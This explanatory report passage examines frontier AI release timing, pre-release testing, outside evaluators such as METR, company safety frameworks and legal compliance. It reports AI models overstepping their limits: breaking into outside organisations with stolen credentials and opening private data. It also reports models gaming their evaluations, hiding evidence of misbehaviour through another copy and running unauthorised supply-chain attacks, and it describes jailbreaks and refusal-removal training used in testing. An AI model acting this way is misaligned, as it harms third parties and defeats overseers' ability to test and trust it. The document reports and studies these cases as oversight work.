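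METR compared the models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one number. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's appendix, gives 178.6 for Model 4, 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1. So Model 4, the best internal model, was 4.1 points ahead of Opus 5.5, about twice the gap between the two released models.

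Other companies also had stronger models internally than they had released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model completes at a given success rate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour and a half at an 80% success rate, and METR judged that the internal models probably reached three to four hours. At a 50% success rate, the figures were about 12 hours for the public models and at least 16 for the internal ones. The 50% comparison is much less certain because METR's range for the public models ran from 5 to 61 hours.

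METR's main finding in November was that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

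Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison. Staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence. The polls do show that some employees were already using a model the public didn't have.

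The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR got a modestly higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models, but the difference is well inside METR's interval. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that from public models alone, one could claim that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had stayed the same, but that the later internal scores make this claim hard to sustain.

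If the acceleration is real, holding a model back for a given time now leaves the public further behind than it used to. If progress is twice as fast, a company that holds a model for three months gets as far ahead of its customers, on tasks of this kind, as it once did in six. Comparing only the lengths of holds in 2024 and 2026 would therefore understate the 2026 capability gap between what the company had and what it sold.

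Outsiders can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR said that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as necessary to avoid giving others a roadmap. In the February–March exercise, METR reported no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond those it noted in the text.

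A smaller problem is that the codenames make it hard to match the models to commercial releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's report. If either was Model 2, 3 or 4, a reader could calculate the gap between its training and release to within a month or two. But METR gave only the codenames that Anthropic had shared with it, and understood that the company used different ones internally.

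### Harm during the wait

A model can hurt outsiders while a company is still deciding whether to release it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, describes three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue aims that nobody intended while the company used it internally. METR still considered testing before release necessary, but it objected to treating an unreleased model as safe.

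The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which involved OpenAI's unreleased prototype, was an example of the third. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. METR later investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings on 26 August, according to its *Featured Research*.

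Similar cases followed. On 30 July Anthropic reported, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a case in August. In September Google disclosed, only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic's share prospectus described an early version of one model that found a stored password during a test, took administrator access to an outside party's system, changed settings and opened a person's private data. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the intrusions since July have had no significant consequences.

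These incidents affect both L and R in the release rule. L, the harm avoided by fixing a fault before release, can't include harm the model does inside the company, because delaying the release doesn't prevent it. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organisations Anthropic reported all happened during tests. If an extra week of testing might cause another break-in, the expected damage belongs in R, with the other downsides of waiting. The worked example left this damage out, so it slightly overstated how long a company with badly isolated tests should keep testing.

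### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay in which he announced several delays. Only one of them concerned the release of finished models.

| Measure | Effect on general release | Dates that Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing the pretraining of its next model | Indirect: the model will probably arrive later | From November to January, at least six weeks |
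| Pausing the general release of new frontier models until safeguards against misuse improve | Direct | None |
| Limiting internal use of one frontier model during further testing | None | None |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones | None | 14 days from the end of training |

The pretraining delay got most of the attention. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by WPXI, that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

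The paused releases had a different cause. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, did not meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. Some reports combined the two decisions. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company was delaying a model's public release and giving its researchers six more weeks, although the passage he quoted from Amodei gives no length for the release pause. The headline of Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions only the releases, but its text describes the two decisions separately. A reader relying on the combined version would record a six-week hold on a finished model, when the six weeks applied to a model that didn't exist yet.

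The pretraining delay would be hard for outsiders to confirm. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic supplies both dates and decides when the security work is good enough.

Some evidence counts against the suspicion that Anthropic made up the delay for the essay. In its public share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already said that it recently chose to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Investors in the United States can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For that reason, even the blog Tech Trenches believes there was some delay. If the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay, as the blog assumes, Anthropic had decided on it at least five weeks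 before announcing it to the general public. The lengths are compatible, and both documents mention protecting the weights, though the essay adds alignment as a reason.

The prospectus provides only limited evidence about the delay. The statement appears among the risk factors, where a company warns investors about whatever might reduce its profits, and lawyers worry more about leaving a risk out than about putting one in. The statement doesn't give the original start date or establish that Anthropic could have begun in November. A training run can slip because chips arrive late or the data isn't ready, and a company could use the same weeks for security work and describe the whole delay as a safety measure. Ruling that out would require evidence that the hardware and data were ready on the original date.

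The prospectus also gave investors mixed evidence on whether Anthropic would slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. Yet the filing also disclosed a delay that no rival had agreed to match.

The share price doesn't settle how costly the delay was. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, which may mean that investors didn't fear a serious loss. But index funds had to buy the shares regardless, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close.

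The release pause is easier to check in one respect, because everybody can see when a model comes out. If Anthropic releases a more capable model without announcing better classifiers, people will notice. A period without releases is weaker evidence, since a company with no model ready would also release nothing. According to METR's report, Anthropic had finished three unreleased models by the end of October, so it had something to hold back unless it released all three in November. Outsiders still don't know the name of any affected model, its intended launch date, or the test that the classifiers failed.

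### What would let outsiders check

An embedded evaluator could answer most of these questions by comparing a training schedule from October with the computing logs from November. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has given the six researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk-assessment teams have. It has encouraged employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

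These evaluators' freedom to publish matters as much as their access. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's assessments and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms are much better than those of the acceleration study, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish described that study as separate from the embedded arrangement, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work.

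Some evaluators described as "embedded" may have less access or independence than the word suggests. Anthropic's scheme has three levels, and METR was the only evaluator at the top level when UA.News described it. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without approval. Those at the bottom, including the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Johnson, writing later, lists METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture together as embedded with "employee-like access". SecureBio may have moved up by then, or Johnson's description may be too generous. Readers can better judge a favourable verdict from an embedded evaluator if they know whether the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

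METR takes no payment from the companies for this work, though they provide access and free use of their models, and it has criticised Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and shown it a draft internal review. Still, Anthropic could decline to renew METR's invitation, and an evaluator inside one company learns nothing about the dates at another. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

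Dated disclosures would take less work and would cover every company. A system card could state the month in which each stage of training ended, when staff first used the model, when the first outside tester got access, and whether the tested version was the released one. Companies may object that such dates help competitors, but the objection seems weak, at least for dates given only by month. Anthropic could have removed the training dates of Models 2, 3 and 4 from METR's report, but it left them in while removing much else. A register that gave each model one permanent identifier, from the end of training to release, would also solve the problem of codenames.

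Disclosures of this sort need an outside check. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). METR read both the public and the private versions, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". No outsider could have discovered this from the public report. Dates are harder to distort than such estimates, because a false date contradicts logs and emails that an evaluator or a court might later see.

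Whistleblowers can supply the reason for a decision, which logs often lack. An employee may know that the classifiers failed in October, or that the marketing department chose the launch date and the safety team heard about it afterwards. METR's 2025 essay called for much stronger whistleblower protections so that the public could be more confident that companies follow their stated policies. But such reports arrive irregularly and come mostly from people who are unhappy with a decision, so they are more likely to expose a rushed release than an unnecessary delay. One employee's account also covers only what that person saw, so it is far more useful when someone can compare it with a dated record. An employee at Anthropic can now take a concern about a release date to METR's researchers in the same building without going to the press.

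## Whether the testing was enough

In the release rule, the quality of a company's testing is d, the chance that a week of testing finds a hidden fault. An outsider can't estimate d from dates without also knowing what the testers did, which version of the model they had, and how much of it the company let them see.

### The five steps of testing

Testers first draw out everything the model can do. They then measure its dangerous abilities and attack its safeguards. The company fixes the problems they find, and then somebody tests the version that will ship. More computing power or staff shortens some of these steps much more than others.

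| Step | What extra computing power or staff can speed up | What takes calendar time anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out full ability | Repeated attempts, better tools and prompts | Training the model further on dangerous subjects, and adjusting the method between runs |
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | Automated questions, thousands at once | Studies with human volunteers, and single tasks that take many hours |
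| Attacking the safeguards | More attackers, automated attacks | Thinking of an attack that nobody has tried |
| Fixing what testers found | Software patches and new filters | Retraining the model |
| Retesting the version that will ship | Repeating the automated tests | Waiting for the fix, since retesting can't start before it |

Testers call the first step elicitation. It matters because a model that refuses a question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its open-weight model of 2025, the release version scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and that this copy beat the human experts.

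A score on a dangerous-capability test is also hard to interpret without a human baseline. For one set of laboratory questions, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer them to provide that baseline. For another set, scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used and devised three realistic errors for each, and 12 other experts then tried to correct the errors. This work is slow, but a company can do it before the model exists and reuse the results for later models.

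How long it takes to break a safeguard depends a lot on who is trying. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, attacked the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Greater access to the system also helps. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI gave it versions that didn't refuse requests and let it read the safety monitor's reasoning, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

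Some flaws can be fixed quickly. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found two in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The weaknesses exposed by the Hugging Face break-in took longer to fix. OpenAI isolated its test environments better, added monitoring of its agents and paused training of new models for two weeks. A spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) said that GPT-6 Astra was weeks late, partly because of the pause and partly because OpenAI took extra time to make the launch safe. Sometimes a company decides not to release a model at all, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

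Retesting is probably the easiest step to skip. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI reported its jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes retrying the jailbreaks from earlier rounds and running new automated attacks. This is a good way to catch old weaknesses but offers less assurance against a new method a human expert might invent.

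### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week to evaluate o3, compared with up to six months for GPT-4. One of them called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI released o3 five days after the Financial Times article appeared.

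Testers did not discover dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 until two months into their work, according to a person cited by Windows Central. If a fault takes an average of eight weeks to find, testers who have only one week will miss it about 88% of the time. But GPT-4's testers may not have started looking for those capabilities until the second month. In that case, a company that now knew what to look for might find the same ones in its next model within days.

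Two of the other complaints have little to do with the number of days. OpenAI had committed to special tests for misuse, such as making biological weapons. These tests can involve training the model further on specialised data to see how dangerous it could become. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini mentioned a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Testers also worked on checkpoints (copies saved during development), which a former technical employee called bad practice.

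OpenAI defended its methods, saying that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required it to test models by training them further.

The argument from automation is reasonable, since much of the months spent testing GPT-4 probably went into inventing tests that OpenAI could reuse for o3. But automation doesn't answer the complaint about further training, because testing an unmodified model faster still doesn't show what an attacker could train it to do. OpenAI could settle the question about checkpoints by publishing scores for both versions. Outsiders have some reason to ask, since the o3 that ARC Prize tested in December 2024 differed from the version OpenAI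 released.

The article's anonymous sources were evidently unhappy, so they may not be typical of OpenAI's testers. But Windows Central recalls a similar, earlier complaint about GPT-4o. A 2024 report said OpenAI sent invitations to the model's launch party before its safety team had run the tests.

### What outside testers got in 2026

The same complaint came up fifteen months later, in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with a limited number of requests, which ran out before they could finish a large test.

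Good tests were also getting more expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the deadlines were short and access was poor because the arrangement was voluntary. He told Axios that evaluators depend on the companies' permission and so have to "stay on their good side".

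Like OpenAI, Anthropic has set a short deadline for outside evaluators. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also reports that evaluators' time before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days across the industry. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, find errors in their own methods and rerun the tests.

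Charnock and colleagues also distinguish three degrees of access. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access gives full access to those workings and lets testers train the model further. They suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while grey-box access may suit a model with a significant jump in ability. White-box access may suit a step-change in ability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the test results. Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who can switch off the safeguards could leak the method or misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues think that technical controls and the precautions auditors use in other industries could probably address most of these risks.

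METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that fairly good access can still produce an unusable measurement. OpenAI gave METR both the final version and one without the usual safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

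| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it rested partly on the company's own evidence. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed any of its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

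### Why the number of days can mislead

Suppose a test consists of 2,000 tasks and the model needs four hours for each. A company that runs 500 at a time will finish in 16 hours. An outside group that can run only five at a time will need 67 days. If it has only a week, it will complete about a tenth of the test, though both could truthfully report a week of testing. Evaluators can also save time by ending a test once its estimate is precise or stable enough, and AISI has published a tool that does this.

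A small change to a known model needs less testing than a new model does. In November 2025, METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5, which it had already examined at length. According to METR's summary, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and found no changes to the model's design or training that mattered for the risks in question. A short evaluation can be enough in such a case if the change really is small, but that is harder to judge when the company doesn't let evaluators check its description of the change.

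Other tests are uninformative however long they run, because they are too easy or too hard. OpenAI's newer models did so well on its standard test for disallowed content that the company planned to stop publishing the results. It had also dropped high-school-level hacking challenges because they had become too easy. But no model that OpenAI tested alongside gpt-oss could break into any of five simulated computer networks, even with hints. These failures are some reassurance about present ability, but they don't show how close the next model might be to succeeding.

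More time also helps little if the model can tell that it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from this, because OpenAI had noticed such open misconduct and reported it. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't check for this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic's arrangement with embedded evaluators might provide that access.

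In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for GPT-6 Astra as it had for Sol, but acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested limited the results. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release began, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks made through software that the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tasks were different, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but OpenAI's figure alone would have given readers too favourable an impression. Running the same simulation for another month would probably not have corrected it.

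Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier to harm. Some evaluators want outside testing to begin while the company is still training the model. This would also ease the deadline problem, since testers could prepare their methods on early versions and use the last week to check the final one. But testing an early version can't replace testing the final one, because the company may change the model after the tests.

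### OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025

OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss matched the risk better than the account of o3 would suggest. OpenAI delayed the model twice. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reported Altman's explanation for the first delay, in June 2025, which was that the researchers had done "something unexpected and quite amazing". That delay was unrelated to safety. On 11 July, a week before the new launch date, he postponed the release again to allow for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Gizmodo quotes him explaining that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) described the delay as indefinite, but OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

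Anyone could modify the model after that, so OpenAI had to estimate what an attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the answers the trainer wants. They cut refusals to nearly zero by rewarding compliance with unsafe requests. They further trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

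They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had placed below "High", a capability threshold in its safety framework. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. The hacking version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges. SecureBio ran separate biology tests, on which the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open rival at the time.

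Two more open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing and narrowed gpt-oss's lead further. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk. They hadn't given the rival models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method. They read a draft of the paper and had a one-hour session with its authors. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company added training data on correcting faulty laboratory procedures, created a new test from unpublished procedures, and updated an outdated virology test. It declined, among other things, to rerun every test and take the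 best of several attempts, because it expected little further gain.

The reviewers also helped improve a test that much of the decision depended on. According to METR (2025), o3 had already scored higher than the experts on three of four biology tests. The only one left was ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to correct laboratory procedures, and METR therefore asked for further checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

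The review had limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, so the reviewers could not propose a longer study. METR reviewed the method for testing dangerous capabilities and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them, so outsiders can see that gpt-oss did worse than o3 but not how far either model was from the thresholds.

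Even so, OpenAI's testing supported the release date much better than a count of days could have. The company tested a nearly finished version of the model against the kind of attack that open weights make possible, and changed some of its tests when outsiders objected. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this happened during the three extra weeks. No test could cover methods of modifying the model that someone invents later, which is another reason to require a lower chance of a fault before releasing weights.

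### Questions to put to a system card

Some companies publish a system card late or not at all. When there is one, these questions help to show how much the testing could have found:

- Did the testers have the version that shipped? If not, what changed afterwards, and which tests did the company repeat?
- Did they test a version that doesn't refuse requests, with good tools and several attempts at each task? For open weights, did they also train it to be dangerous?
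- What result would have stopped the release, and did the company decide this before it saw the scores?
- Could the tests still distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one, or did every model score close to the maximum or zero?
- How often did the model cheat or recognise a test, and how much do the results change if the cheating counts as success?
- Which outsiders tested the model, for how many working days and with what limits on access? Could the company block their conclusions?
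- Who checked that the fixes worked?

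## Whether the company kept its own rules and the law

Compliance is a narrower standard than good timing. A company can test a model thoroughly and still break a promise, such as one to publish the results before release. If it promised little, it can also release a dangerous model without breaking any promise. But compliance is easier to judge, because an outsider can compare a published rule with the company's public record without estimating the chance of a hidden fault. A broken promise can also do damage even if the model harms nobody, since legislators may have accepted the promise in place of a stricter law.

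### What the frameworks require before release

Most safety frameworks make release depend on capability thresholds, which the company checks by testing the model without its safeguards. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* follows this design closely, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has moved away from it. The table gives OpenAI's conditions as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's as of September 2025.

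| Company | Condition for release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At "High" capability, safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", the company needs them during development too | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | At a "critical capability level", a written argument that the model is safe enough to release | An internal governance body, which must find the argument adequate |
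| Meta | At "high" or "critical" risk, tested safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Anthropic | No general pledge to halt at a fixed capability level. The company publishes risk reports and a safety roadmap | Company leadership, while an oversight trust can request outside review of the risk reports |

Meta's cybersecurity rules show how a test result can delay a release. Testers start with simple break-in exercises against a single, lightly defended target and give the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category of exercise, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower". If the rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and won't release the model in the planned form until the model has attempted harder tasks, such as breaking into a network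 of many machines.

Outsiders can use numbers like these to check whether Meta kept its rule and whether the rule is strict enough. In one example, Meta would accept a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of a set of questions relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. A model could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions under attack and still meet that criterion. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them for more capable models, and it requires strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack. But if Meta released a model that scored 41% under attack, it would have kept to its criterion, so the best criticism would be that the criterion is too weak.

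These conditions mostly leave benefits out. Meta lists a model's expected benefits at the planning stage, but its release condition depends on risk alone, as do OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. (Meta adds that its final decision may consider other factors.) So a company can break these rules by releasing a model too early, but it could withhold a safe and useful model for a year without violating any of them.

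Anthropic originally made a firmer promise than it does now. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in its first policy the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the lead drafter acknowledged that the rewrite moved away from "hard commitments". The drafter pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, including when rivals made no similar commitments, but accepted that the company was responsible for people believing it had bound itself.

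Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers. This gives the trust influence over how well the public understands a risk, but not a veto over a release date. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its rules by July, so anyone checking one of its releases needs the version in force on the release date.

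### How firm the promises are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, all at SaferAI, scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, and marked down phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did it for the fourth, governance. Two more checked the results for consistency.

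| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

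The bottom row describes an imaginary company that adopts the best existing commitment on every criterion. It would score three times the median, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow established methods such as internal audits. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The most important weakness for release dates is that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a company promises to release a model only when the risk is "acceptable" and never defines the word, nobody can show that it broke the promise. Most companies also used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often didn't make clear who made the final decision.

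The scores measure what companies wrote down, so they can mislead readers about what companies do. A careful company with a vague framework would score lower than a careless one with detailed promises. Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for having a threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model. They scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which assessed more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the frameworks on which they were scored.

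A company can also avoid breaking a rule by removing it. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI published the final framework in August without those thresholds. It may have had good reasons for the change, but without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether xAI was fixing a flawed rule or excusing its own release.

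### Late and missing documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card, a short version of a system card, about three weeks later. Critics said the delay broke promises Google had made to governments in 2023 and 2024 to report on the safety of important new models. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model beforehand, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Calling the release experimental is a poor excuse, because the public could already use the model and an experimental version can do as much harm as a finished one. But the late card doesn't show that Google tested the model late, and Google's account of its tests may well be true.

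OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and didn't need one. Critics objected because the model was better than GPT-4o, particularly at programming. OpenAI's argument is partly convincing, since it already offered stronger reasoning models and GPT-4.1 probably added little danger. But the argument lets OpenAI decide which of its own models count as frontier models.

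xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues note. That is a clearer breach than either of the cases above, because it doesn't depend on the meaning of "experimental" or "frontier".

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model in December 2025 with a technical report that described its performance but no safety tests. DeepSeek had neither published a framework nor signed the commitments that other companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, so it can say that it broke no promise. Its omission is still the most worrying of the four, because the release could not be undone and anyone who wanted to know what a modified copy might do had to find out after the release. DeepSeek may have tested the model privately, but nobody outside the company could judge how well.

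### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

In January 2026 California's SB 53 turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about their compliance. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

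The first accusation came within weeks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides.

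OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model.

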